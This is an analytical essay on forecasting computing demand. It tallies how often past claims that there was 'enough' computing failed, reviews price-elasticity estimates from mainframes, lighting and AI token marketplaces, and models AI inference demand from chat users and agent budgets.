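Sceptics can also misuse definitions, because almost any product reaches a plateau if it is defined narrowly enough. Knowing that sales of compact-disc players had peaked, for example, would not be very informative. Each side should therefore name the figure that would change its mind. Someone who believes PC sales have plateaued could concede if annual shipments pass the 2012 level of 350 million before 2031. Someone who believes demand for computing as a whole is endless could concede if the total arithmetic capacity sold each year, in chips of every kind, stops growing for three years while its price keeps falling.

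## Counting how often predictions of enough were wrong

Anyone can defend or attack claims that there is enough computing by picking the right examples. Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that most arguments about forecasts of ten years or more work this way, with optimists listing forecasts that look prescient and pessimists listing ones that failed badly. The alternative is to set rules for which cases to include, apply them to every case, and count how often the predictions were wrong. This gives a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a defined set of comparable past cases.

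### Rules for the count

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) is a good model for this count. Mullins included only forecasts that had a clear date, were old enough to check, came from an identifiable method and used specific language. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so one made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003.

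Claims of enough need slightly different rules. A claim counts if a record from the time gives its substance or the speaker confirmed it. It needs a date and a horizon, the period for which there was supposed to be enough. If neither the wording nor the context gives a horizon, ten years is a reasonable default, since only one of Digital's early address formats lasted that long. The horizon must have passed, unless the claim has already failed. The measure must match what the speaker was talking about. Tony Abbott added up video streams, so his 25 megabits should be tested against the speed households use at their busiest, not the speed they buy.

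Ideally, someone who doesn't know the outcomes would choose the measures. Mullins's team registered its plan publicly in advance. Nobody can do that for the 640K limit, so hindsight will somewhat influence the choice of measures whatever the rules are.

One new case meets the rules. In a November 1988 mailing list thread about when internet addresses would run out (Smith, Cerf and Kastenholz, 1988, *Running out of Internet addresses?*), Jeff Makey calculated that with 4.2 million network numbers, registrars could hand out 115 a day for 100 years. He saw no problem in the foreseeable future. One subscriber replied that people had said the same of address spaces "so many times". Makey's total was about twice the number Cerf gave in the same thread. More importantly, nearly all the numbers were for small networks. Only about 16,000 were for medium-sized ones, and at 115 a day those would have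 lasted less than five months. Engineers had to abandon the whole scheme in 1993.

| Resource | Year | Claim | Horizon | Outcome | Years until overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | By 1952 | IBM: five orders for the 701 | One sales trip | 18 orders | Under 1 |
| Computers | Early 1950s | IBM: 50 sales of the 650 | Ten years (default) | Nearly 2,000 built | A few |
| Program memory | 1970 | Digital: the PDP-11 remedies the usual shortage of addresses | Ten years (default) | Memory management added | 2 |
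| Network numbers | 1974 | Cerf and Kahn: 256 networks seem sufficient | Ten years (default) | Address classes, 1981 | 7 |
| Program memory | 1975 | Digital: 32-bit addresses will last until 1999 | 24 years | 64-bit successor, 1992 | 17 |
| PC memory | 1981 | Gates: 640K will last about ten years | Ten years | Users complained | 5 or 6 |
| Network numbers | 1988 | Makey: a century's supply | 100 years | Flexible block sizes, 1993 | 5 |
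| Storage | 1997 | Lesk: room for all information by 2000 | 2000 | Probably held; data outgrew storage in 2007 | 10, after the horizon |
| PC speed | 2002 | Bass and Christensen: ordinary users have enough | Ten years (default) | Largely held | Not overturned |
| Home broadband | 2013 | Abbott: 25 Mbps is enough | About 2019 | Held for streaming | Not overturned |
| Home broadband | 2013 | Broadband Stakeholder Group: 19 Mbps for the average home | 2023 | Held for streaming | Not overturned |
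| Home broadband | 2013 | Esteves: no need for a gigabit | Ten years (default) | Held for peak use | Not overturned |

The rules exclude several well-known predictions. Howard Aiken's remark is well documented, but nobody has counted the machines needed for the special use he had in mind. Ken Olsen's 1983 prediction was about which kind of computer businesses would choose, not how much computing they wanted. Cerf said 32-bit addresses were enough for an experiment, which was true. Webb's forecast for mobile data can't be checked until 2027.

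### The share that failed

Seven of the twelve claims failed within their horizons, or 58 per cent. With so few cases the true rate could be quite different. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, which for a share p in a sample of n is

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 7/12 and n = 12, the interval runs from 32 to 81 per cent. The data are therefore compatible with claims of enough failing one time in three or four times in five.

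Adding the badly sourced predictions means adding Watson's five computers, Darwin's one machine for Britain, Hartree's four and Olsen's remark about homes. All four failed within ten years, which raises the share to 69 per cent. Other defensible choices move it even further:

| Cases and scoring | Overturned | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented claims | 7 of 12 | 58% | 32–81% |
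| With the four badly sourced predictions | 11 of 16 | 69% | 44–86% |
| Documented, with Mullins's 30 per cent tolerance | 5 of 12 | 42% | 19–68% |
| Documented, with Abbott and the Broadband Stakeholder Group scored by speed bought | Probably 9 of 12 | 75% | 47–91% |
| Documented, plus design limits nobody described as enough | 8 of 18 | 44% | 25–66% |

Without the 30 per cent tolerance, two more claims would count as wrong. The VAX's designers expected their limit to last 24 years, and it lasted seven years less than that, just within the tolerance of 7.2 years. Cerf and Kahn's 256 network numbers lasted seven of their default ten years, which only just passes. The last row adds the other six limits from the earlier table of address formats, each with the default horizon of ten years. Only the Motorola 68000's limit failed in that time.

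The intervals are also too narrow. The formula assumes independent cases drawn at random, but of the twelve claims, two came from IBM, two came from Digital's engineers, two concerned the same internet numbering scheme, and three were about home broadband in a single year.

### How the sample is skewed

Lists of foolish predictions contain only failures. The USENIX slide has five and a University of Cape Town list has six, all without sources. Watson, Olsen and Gates appear on both. The Cape Town list even includes a 1949 *Popular Mechanics* forecast that future computers might weigh only 1.5 tons, which was literally correct but far too conservative.

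Suppose people are r times as likely to record a failed claim as a successful one. Then

observed odds of failure = r × true odds of failure

The observed odds of failure here are 7 to 5. If failed predictions are three times as likely as correct ones to survive in the record, the true odds are 7 to 15 and the failure rate is 32 per cent. If they are five times as likely, the rate is 22 per cent. Nobody has measured this ratio for claims about computing, but a value of three would not be surprising.

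People forget correct estimates because nothing happens afterwards. In January 1991 the Internet Activities Board, which oversaw the internet's design, met to discuss its future. According to notes preserved with Smith and colleagues' thread, Cerf worked out how many devices the internet should allow for. He divided the US population of 250 million by four to get households, allowed three connections for each (the home and two workers), and multiplied by ten for safety. That gave about 2 billion for the United States, and he put the world total at 36 billion. About 30 billion devices are online today, so his estimate was unusually accurate, but lists of famous predictions leave it out.

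Predictions with long horizons also skew the count towards failures, because they can be proved wrong before their end date but not proved right. Makey's claim could enter the table in 2026 only because it failed, since a correct one would not be due until 2088. Similarly, any 1992 prediction that 64-bit addresses would last for fifty years could be counted before 2042 only if it failed.

The resources that grew are also the ones people write about. The economist John Kay made a similar point about the predictions for the year 2000 that the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published in the 1960s. Someone who projected past progress forward from 1966 would have expected far more progress in materials, transport, medicines and daily life than happened, and too little only in electronics. Kay suggested that this one extraordinary sector may have misled people about how fast everything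 else changes. The base rate here comes entirely from electronics, so it can't be applied to claims that the world has enough cars or housing, and it may not apply to the power stations and buildings that computing needs.

In the table, all seven claims made before 1990 failed, and all five made since have held. The early claims were about machines and addresses, which programs and organisations use up, while three of the later ones were about household broadband, where viewers' time and eyesight limit demand. The difference in results therefore doesn't show that forecasters improved.

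### What larger studies of forecasts found

Several researchers have scored large sets of technology forecasts. Most of these forecasts predict that something will arrive, not that demand for it will stop, so the scores measure general forecasting ability.

*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) assessed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute had called very likely by 2000. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and a forecast passed if its average rating was in the top two grades. Pervasive business use of computers came near the top and human hibernation at the bottom. About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed, whereas Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected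 90 to 95 per cent to come true. The pass rate was about 80 per cent in computers and communication, and no other field got above 50.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored about 300 forecasts with the 30 per cent tolerance. Only two of the nine attributes they examined, method and time horizon, made a significant difference to accuracy. Numerical methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. A follow-up that verified 1,055 forecasts found the same two effects, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

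Mullins's study, which Muehlhauser commissioned, covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology, and every forecast looked at least ten years ahead. Success rates hardly varied with the length of the forecast, at 34 per cent for ten years, 33 per cent for 11 to 20 years, and 36 per cent for longer periods. Forecasts that extrapolated a numerical trend succeeded 48 per cent of the time and expert forecasts 16 per cent, although all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report.

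*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) evaluated 81 predictions from the 1990s about warfare in 2020, which scored much higher. Ten army scientists assessed whether each technology existed.

| Study | Forecasts scored | Overall success | Computing and information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, from 1967 for 2000 | About 45% | About 80% |
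| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond | Better than other fields |
| Mullins | 435, ten years or more | 35% | Not separated; 37% for all technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, from the 1990s for 2020 | 76% | 87% |

Much of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti counted a prediction as correct if anyone in a developed country had tested, sold or fielded the technology by 2020, even if it was experimental or arrived fifteen years early. Fye and colleagues required the right date. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that nobody counted the technologies forecasters failed to predict, which is the kind of error people tend to make when they claim that computing demand has reached its limit.

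Scores for individual forecasters vary even more. Luu, a software engineer who graded well-known futurists, put Ray Kurzweil at 7 per cent, while the futurist blog Hinesight reports Kurzweil's own score for himself as 78 per cent. The two may not have covered the same predictions. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent, mainly because Caplan makes very conservative predictions and bets against other people's bad ones. As Muehlhauser points out, without a baseline, such as a simple extrapolation or a poll taken at the time, nobody can tell skill from a choice of easy questions. He was not convinced by the random guesses that Fye and colleagues and Mullins used as baselines. The tally of twelve also lacks a baseline, and none of its speakers gave a probability.

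The study closest to the question is *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions that things would stay as they were did no better or worse than predictions of change, and specific expertise didn't help. So a claim that demand will stop growing is not suspect just because it predicts no change. In computing, such claims have had a worse record than predictions of growth, if Albright's 80 per cent is a fair guide. The comparison may be uneven, though, because Kahn and Wiener chose innovations they thought very likely, while the twelve claims include guesses made in passing.

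### Passed eventually or passed in time

Mullins records separately whether an event ever happened ("realized") and whether it happened near the predicted date ("successful"). People arguing about how much computing is enough usually merge the two, and treat the fact that users eventually passed a limit as proof that more capacity would have been a good purchase.

By 2026 users had passed eight of the twelve limits in the table. They passed only four within five years of the claim, or five if Gates's critics complained early enough. Four of twelve is 33 per cent, with an interval from 14 to 61 per cent. A buyer whose equipment wears out in five years should use that figure, while a designer choosing an address format that will outlive several generations of machines should use eight of twelve. For example, the world's data outgrew its storage ten years after Lesk's claim, but a manufacturer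 that had built enough tape in 1997 for the demand of 2007 would have scrapped most of it unsold.

Exceeding a limit can also do little harm. Bell and Strecker had a rule that "any well-designed machine can be evolved through at least one major change". The PDP-11 remained Digital's main source of income after it went through such a change.

Numerical trends help most with timing. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The VAX fits this finding. Its designers extrapolated the growth of memory, and of the claims about addresses that stated their own time horizon, only theirs was accurate to within 30 per cent. Makey's calculation used many numbers but did not extrapolate a trend.

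### Using the base rate

Without other information, a new claim that there is enough computing has roughly even odds of failing within the period it covers. The true failure rate is probably below 58 per cent because of selection effects, though scoring claims by what people buy would raise it. This is enough to reject both the rule that such claims always fail and the assumption that a careful expert's estimate is safe, so investors and regulators should plan for both outcomes.

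Other information about a prediction should count for more than the average. A prediction about something people watch or listen to belongs with the broadband cases, and one about something software uses belongs with the address limits, all five of which failed. AI inference belongs partly in each group, since people read some of the output and agents use the rest.

The base rate does not measure how large an error will be. The failed predictions in the table were off by factors ranging from under four, for the IBM 701, to forty, for the 650. The rate is also not evidence of whether new capacity would repay its cost, because none of the twelve claims gave a price at which demand would stop, and the table contains no forecasts of growth that did not happen. One new case would barely change the rate. When Webb's forecast comes due in 2027, the share overturned will become 54 per cent if he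 is right and 62 per cent if he is wrong.

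## Measuring whether cheaper computing raises total spending

The base rate leaves out price, which largely determines whether new capacity can pay for itself. Total spending rises after a price cut only if the price elasticity of demand is above one. Economists' estimates for mainframes, lamps and AI models range from about 0.06 to nearly 2.

### How economists estimate elasticity

The simplest method compares two dates:

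ε = ln(Q₂/Q₁) / ln(p₁/p₂)

where Q is the quantity bought and p the price. If the price halves and use triples, the elasticity is 1.58. With more data, researchers plot the logarithm of quantity against the logarithm of price and measure the slope.

This formula works only if nothing else changes, but in computing almost everything else does. Incomes grow and more people learn what a new machine can do, so the formula counts sales that would have happened anyway as an effect of the price cut. Differences in quality make the effect of price look smaller than it is, because better products tend to cost more and still outsell worse ones.

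Sellers also set prices partly in response to demand. Google more than tripled the price of its Gemini 2.5 Flash model in July 2025, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek nearly quadrupled that of V4 Flash in August 2026. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026), both companies were ending promotional launch prices after users had adopted the models. Someone who saw only the high prices and heavy use might conclude that buyers don't mind paying more. The usual solution is to find a price change whose cause is unrelated to demand, but such changes are rare.

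### Mainframes and lamps

Gregory Chow, an economist then working at IBM, made an early estimate for computers in *Technological Change and the Demand for Computers* (1967). A computer built in 1965 did far more than one built in 1954, so he first needed a yearly price for a computer with fixed abilities. He related the rents of new models to their multiplication speed, memory size and memory access time, and calculated that the rent for fixed abilities fell by roughly a fifth a year. Because computers were new, customers would have kept adding them for a while even at a constant price, so Chow assumed that the number in use moved part of the way each year towards the number customers wanted at that year's price. The price elasticity of the number they wanted was about 1.4.

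In *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* (1996), Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used US government data to estimate that the price elasticity of demand for computers was about 1.3. At that elasticity, a tenfold fall in price doubles total spending. He also used the estimate to calculate that computers bought in 1987 were worth $50 billion to $70 billion more to Americans than they had paid.

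Both estimates use national totals from years when prices kept falling and the economy grew. The effect of anything else that rose steadily, such as the supply of software or trained programmers, is hard to separate statistically from the effect of falling prices. The true elasticities may therefore be somewhat lower, although programmers wrote much of that software because cheaper machines had made it worth writing.

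Lighting has a much longer record. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson, in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012), found that the price of light in Britain fell about 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000 while total use rose 40,000-fold. The simple formula gives an elasticity of 1.3. But the population grew more than fivefold, and calculating from use per person gives only 1.1. People also became much richer, which explains part of the growth in use per person.

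Fouquet and Pearson estimated the effects of income and price separately and allowed both to change over time. They found that price elasticity rose to about 1.7 in the second half of the nineteenth century, then fell rapidly to well below one in the twentieth. Cheaper light therefore raised total spending for some decades and later reduced it. The fall fits Marshall's view that elasticity falls as people get all they want. He did not predict the earlier rise, which may have happened because gas pipes and better lamps had to spread before most households could respond to a lower price.

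### How rarely energy savings backfire

Energy researchers study the same question using what they call rebound, the share of an expected saving that increased use cancels. If an engine needs one per cent less fuel for each job, total fuel use falls by (1 − ε) per cent, where ε is the elasticity, so the rebound equals ε. A rebound above 100 per cent, which researchers call backfire, is the Jevons effect.

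Jevons thought that using a resource more efficiently increased its consumption "as a rule" (quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing*, 2024). The economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes later argued that this effect, called backfire, is inevitable. *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016) calls it "at least a reasonable hypothesis" and notes that some researchers deny it altogether.

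Most measured rebound effects are far too small to raise total energy use. Steve Sorrell's review for the UK Energy Research Centre, *The Rebound Effect* (2007), put direct rebound for household heating, cooling and car travel in rich countries at under 30 per cent. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2016), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, concluded that the literature does not support claims that rebound will reverse energy savings. Estimates for whole economies are higher, because people spend the money they save on fuel on other things that take energy to make. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) judged that economy-wide rebound may erode more than half of the expected energy savings.

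Much of the direct evidence comes from households that already had warm homes and cars, so they resemble twentieth-century users of light. Businesses that have only just started using AI may be more like British users of light in 1850. If so, the energy studies are a poor guide to AI now but will be a better one later.

### Three studies of one AI marketplace

Most of the evidence on AI comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to hundreds of models. Customers can switch models by changing one string of text. They are mostly software developers. The data largely exclude consumer products such as ChatGPT and large companies with negotiated contracts.

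| Study | What it compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Different models, whatever their quality | 0.05–0.07 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Different models of equal measured ability | 0.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | One model before and after its price changed | 0.9 (0.4–1.5) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Implied by sellers' profit margins | 1.4–1.9 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Sellers of the same model, day to day | Just above 1 |

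The lowest figure comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They plotted each model's use against its price, and on the trend line a 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. They read this as inelastic demand, but the line compares models of different quality. Claude Sonnet 4 cost 54 times as much per token as IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro and handled nearly 8,000 times as many tokens, presumably because it is a far better model. The comparison doesn't show how use of Claude Sonnet 4 would change if its price fell.

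Aubakirova and colleagues also saw signs of the Jevons effect among cheap, capable models such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which developers built into many products. They did not try to establish cause and effect.

Using data from the same marketplace, Zhang and colleagues adjusted for each model's measured ability, speed and maximum input length, and got 0.7. Differences in model quality probably explain most of the tenfold gap between the two results. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable than another at the same price has about fifteen times the share of tokens.

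They also tried to find a price change unrelated to demand. In January 2025 DeepSeek released two models at about a tenth of its rivals' prices. The researchers treated this as a natural experiment and tested whether the models most expensive relative to DeepSeek's lost more share over the next eight weeks. The result looked strong, but the same calculation gave about the same answer for every other eight-week window in their data. Rivals had hardly changed their prices, so the test had measured only the ordinary difference between cheap and expensive models.

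Profit margins suggest a higher figure. A seller facing an elasticity below one could take in more money by raising its price and selling less, so it has reason to raise it. The most profitable margin, as a share of price, is 1 divided by the elasticity. Zhang and colleagues compared the prices charged by developers of freely downloadable models with the lowest price from an outside company running the same model, and found a median margin of 73 per cent. That implies an elasticity of about 1.4, or 1.9 if a developer allows for the sales its models take from each other. The method assumes that sellers are maximising profit today, so it overstates elasticity if they are holding prices down to win customers.

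Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service to estimate the price elasticity of demand for AI models. Their most credible estimate was just above one. It uses daily price changes and compares companies selling the same model, which removes differences in quality. They call their estimates preliminary and say they could not fully remove the influence of demand on price.

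### Switching models or buying more

Demirer and colleagues conclude that there is "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects", although an elasticity just above one seems to imply that cheaper tokens slightly raise total spending. Their reasoning is sound. When one company cuts its price for a model, some of its new customers have switched from another company selling the same model, and OpenRouter can make that switch automatically by sending requests to the cheapest seller. Those customers raise the company's sales without adding to total sales, so the short-run elasticity for the whole market is probably below one.

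The estimates from Zhang and colleagues have the same limit, because they explain each model's share of the market in a given week. If a business starts buying tokens because every model has become cheaper, the market grows, but their method doesn't count that growth. Their 0.7 therefore measures how easily buyers switch models and provides almost no evidence about total demand.

Slow adjustment has the opposite effect. Developers have to test a new model on their own work before they switch, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that about a third of the eventual response to a change arrives within three weeks and half within five and a half weeks. Their direct estimate of the full long-run response to price is 6.3 with a standard error of 5.2, which is compatible with almost any elasticity.

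Redesigning a business takes longer than switching models. In *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, Peterson (2026) reports that output tokens grew about fourfold between June 2025 and March 2026 at firms that already subscribed to ChatGPT Enterprise at the start. He attributes such growth to firms building models into their systems and changing how they work. Falling token prices are unlikely to be the direct cause, since an employee with a subscription normally pays nothing extra for one more answer. The firms were in much the same position as Marshall's households, which paid a fixed annual charge for water, and they took months to work out how much they wanted to use.

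### Which price fell

The size of an elasticity also depends on which price the researcher uses. Zhang and colleagues calculated several for the period from early 2024 to October 2026:

| Price of tokens | Change per year |
|---|---|
| For a fixed level of ability and other features | −71% |
| Average actually paid | −17% |
| Models already on sale, each counted equally | −14% |
| Models already on sale, weighted by use | About +11% |

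The gap between the top two rows arises because buyers keep moving to better models. Demirer and colleagues found the same thing. The price of 2023's state-of-the-art ability had fallen about a thousandfold, while the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a version of the study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. According to a passage from it quoted in asator's German blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the intelligence score of the model handling the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

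Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. The flagship result is partly due to how he sorted the models. He counted a model as a flagship only if it cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so one whose price fell to $4 would have left the group.

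Studies of price at equal ability therefore leave out the demand that better models add. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a gain of one standard deviation in ability, about what the best models achieve in a year, wins a model as much market share as cutting its price to between a quarter and a fiftieth of its original level. The range is wide because the elasticity is so uncertain.

Measuring spending in dollars avoids having to decide what counts as a token. The Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, reports that American firms spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. If the price of a fixed level of ability fell by 71 per cent over the same year, the elasticity would be about 1.3, the same as Brynjolfsson's. That almost certainly overstates the response to price, because it attributes all the growth from firms discovering AI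 to cheaper tokens, and because the budgets include software and other things besides tokens.

### Longer requests

Cheaper tokens can also lead existing customers to use more of them on each task. The clearest sign is that requests from coding agents grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, according to Zhang and colleagues. Across all paid models, the typical request up to May 2026 was about 2,700 tokens.

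If cheaper tokens caused the whole increase, the estimated elasticity depends heavily on which price is used. The price of a fixed level of ability roughly halved over those seven months, which gives an elasticity of about 1.5. The average price paid fell by only about 10 per cent, which gives nearly 10. Neither figure is reliable, because models got better at long tasks and developers kept rewriting their agents over the same period. Providers also charge far less for text they have already processed, which makes up much of what an agent sends, so requests nearly three times as long may have cost much less than three times as much.

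Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how price affects the length of requests across models. Their estimates ranged from −0.12 to +0.19 depending on the method, so they could not tell whether higher prices lengthen or shorten requests. Developers send complicated work to the most capable models, which are usually expensive, and this hides any effect of price.

Their theoretical argument is stronger. A firm can spend tokens on longer reasoning, more context or more calls to outside tools, and each addition improves the result by less than the one before. The firm keeps adding steps until the next one is worth no more than its tokens, so a lower price makes further steps worthwhile. In a simplified version with fixed output, d steps are worth V·d^ν, where V is a constant and ν is between 0 and 1. Each step uses k tokens at price p. The most profitable number of steps is

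d = (νV / pk)^(1/(1−ν))

The elasticity of demand for these extra tokens is 1/(1−ν), which always exceeds one. With ν at 0.5, a tenfold price cut makes the firm use a hundred times as many. This assumes that every extra step adds something. If the answer is already right after ten steps, the firm has no reason to buy an eleventh, however cheap it is, and the elasticity falls to zero. The number of tokens that a task needs in any case doesn't depend on price.

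In *The Headless Firm* (2026), the cost of giving a task to an agent is the cost of computing plus the chance of an error times the damage it would do. Suppose a task uses $1 of tokens and has a 1 per cent chance of a $1,000 error, so its full cost is $11. Free tokens would cut that by only 9 per cent, which gives a firm little reason to hand agents many more such tasks. But if spending another $1 on tokens to check the work halves the chance of an error, it saves $5 and is worth buying. Cheap tokens may therefore increase the computing used on each task more than the number of tasks.

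*Judgement in the Age of Jev* applies similar reasoning to organisations that use AI to check work. It predicts that total checking will grow if the price falls a long way, much worthwhile checking is not yet done, and other costs don't dominate. It presents this as a hypothesis for research, which also fairly describes the whole case for a Jevons effect in AI.

### When sellers ration

A price cut cannot increase use if the seller has no spare chips. Customers want more tokens at the lower price but run into usage limits or slow responses, so the researcher records a small increase and a low elasticity. When new data centres open, use jumps with no change in price, and the researcher attributes the jump to something else. Peterson raises the possibility that available computing is limiting paying demand, and Epoch AI thought a shortage was near. If they are right, short-run elasticity estimates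 from 2026 are too low.

Rationing also affects prices, because a seller that is short of chips has little reason to pass on lower costs. So customers may not yet have seen prices low enough to show how much computing they would buy.

### What a tenfold price fall would do

If the price of a fixed level of ability falls 71 per cent a year, it falls tenfold in about 22 months. If the elasticity ε stays constant over that period, use grows by a factor of 10^ε and spending changes by a factor of 10^(ε−1).

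| Elasticity | Where it comes from | Use multiplies by | Spending multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Trend line across all models | 1.15 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | Models of equal ability | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | Sellers of the same model | 12.6 | 1.26 |
| 1.5 | Close to Chow's figure for mainframes | 32 | 3.2 |

A $100 billion market would shrink to $11 billion at the lowest elasticity and grow to about $320 billion at the highest. The lowest is probably not a valid measure of total demand, since it doesn't account for quality. The others all remain possible, and the market could halve or triple depending on which is right.

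The amount of computing needed depends on why the price falls. If the price of a token falls by 90 per cent because engineers can produce it with a tenth of the chip time, total chip time changes by the same factor as spending, so an elasticity of 1.1 means 26 per cent more of both. If the price falls that far because sellers accept lower margins, each token takes as much chip time as before, and the same elasticity means 12.6 times as much chip time in total. Demand for chips would then rise steeply while the companies that own them earned little more.

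Lighting is a reason to doubt that the elasticity would stay constant. Suppose it is 1.5 until the price has fallen to about a third of its starting level, and 0.7 for the rest of the tenfold fall. Use still grows 12.6-fold and spending still ends 26 per cent higher, as with a constant 1.1, but spending first rises by 78 per cent and then falls by 29 per cent. An investor who measured the elasticity during the rise and assumed it would stay at 1.5 would build for a market two and a half times its actual final size.

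## Forecasting demand for AI inference

Price is only one of the reasons people use more AI. A forecaster can keep the others in view by building demand up from its parts:

C = U × n × k × c

U is the number of users, n the number of tasks each user gives the AI in a day, k the number of tokens a task takes, and c the computation each token requires. Their product, C, is the computation users want each day, which a forecaster can compare with what the world's chips can deliver. If all four factors grow by 50 per cent in a year, C grows about fivefold. If two of them then level off while the others keep growing at 50 per cent, C grows 2.25-fold a year.

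Chat and agents need separate forecasts. A person reads each chat answer, so human attention limits demand for chat. Agents work unattended, so budgets and the value of their work limit demand for them.

### Chat and human attention

OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (新浪网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives over 1.2 billion for September 2026. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to over a billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Both services grew by about half in a year. At that rate, ChatGPT would have more weekly users than there are people on Earth in under five years, so its growth has to slow before then. Gemini's growth may have slowed already, since it added only about 5 per cent in the latest quarter.

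Tasks per user have more room to grow. Gemini's daily requests rose more than sevenfold in the year to May 2026 while its users slightly more than doubled, so the average user made about three times as many requests.

Reading time limits demand for chat text, and the world could already supply all that people have time to read. At 240 words a minute, someone who spends an hour a day reading AI answers reads about 19,000 tokens. If all eight billion people did this, models would have to write 1.8 billion tokens a second, which is 9 per cent of the 20 billion that Epoch AI estimated Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce on short requests.

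That conclusion depends on how much hidden text the model writes. Many models reason at length before they answer, and Aubakirova and colleagues count this reasoning as output. Ten hidden tokens for each visible one would take up nearly all of the 20 billion. Sellers can also change how much computation each token takes. From 9 October 2026, free Gemini accounts had only Flash-Lite, because Google had withdrawn its Flash and Pro models from them.

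### Agents, budgets and the value of the work

Far fewer people use agents. According to 新浪网, ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's agents for office work and programming, have over 35 million weekly users, about 3 per cent of ChatGPT's total. But the number of tokens these people use doesn't depend on how much they can read. Epoch AI took 35 output tokens a second as the slowest speed users accept. An agent running at that speed for 24 hours writes about 3 million tokens, roughly 160 times what a person reads in an hour.

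If each of those 35 million people kept one agent running day and night, the agents would produce 1.2 billion output tokens a second. That is a fifth of the capacity Epoch AI estimates if each request has 25,000 input tokens, and more than twice the capacity it estimates if each has 128,000.

Cost stops them. At the prices Epoch AI used, the nonstop agent would cost about $36 a day on Kimi K2.6 and $180 on Claude Opus 4.7. Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026) reports that in October Apple lowered the daily limit for some engineers from $300 to $200, and may lower it to $100 for some teams. At $100, an engineer could run the agent on Claude Opus 4.7 for about 13 hours a day. Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months, according to Fortune (2026), and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month, or about $50 a day.

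Other companies did much the same. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) adds Meta and AT&T, and *Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for* (Moore, 2026) reports new limits at Microsoft. The data company Databricks is an exception and sets no cap for its engineers, according to *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流* (张), a Chinese financial news report.

Budgets depend on what the work is worth. Suppose an engineer costs an employer $200,000 a year. Tokens at $300 a day cost $75,000 over 250 working days, so they pay for themselves only if they raise the engineer's output by at least 37.5%. At $100 a day, the output needs to rise by only 12.5%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that costs rose at many workplaces without a similar rise in productivity, which would explain why they cut the allowance.

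Accenture's approach ties spending to value more directly. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) describes a leaked memo saying that the consultancy pays centrally for $29 of Claude per person per month, and that staff need authorisation and a project to charge for anything above this. Accenture denies that $29 is a firm limit. Some of its staff had reportedly been spending up to $1,000 a month, and they would have to decide whether the extra usage is worth charging to a client's project.

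Token use can grow even if spending stays flat. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of a fixed level of ability fell by 71 per cent a year. If that continues, the same money will buy 3.4 times as many tokens of that ability a year later. But buyers have mostly moved up to better models, so the average price they paid fell by only 17 per cent a year. At that rate, the same money buys only 1.2 times as many tokens after a year.

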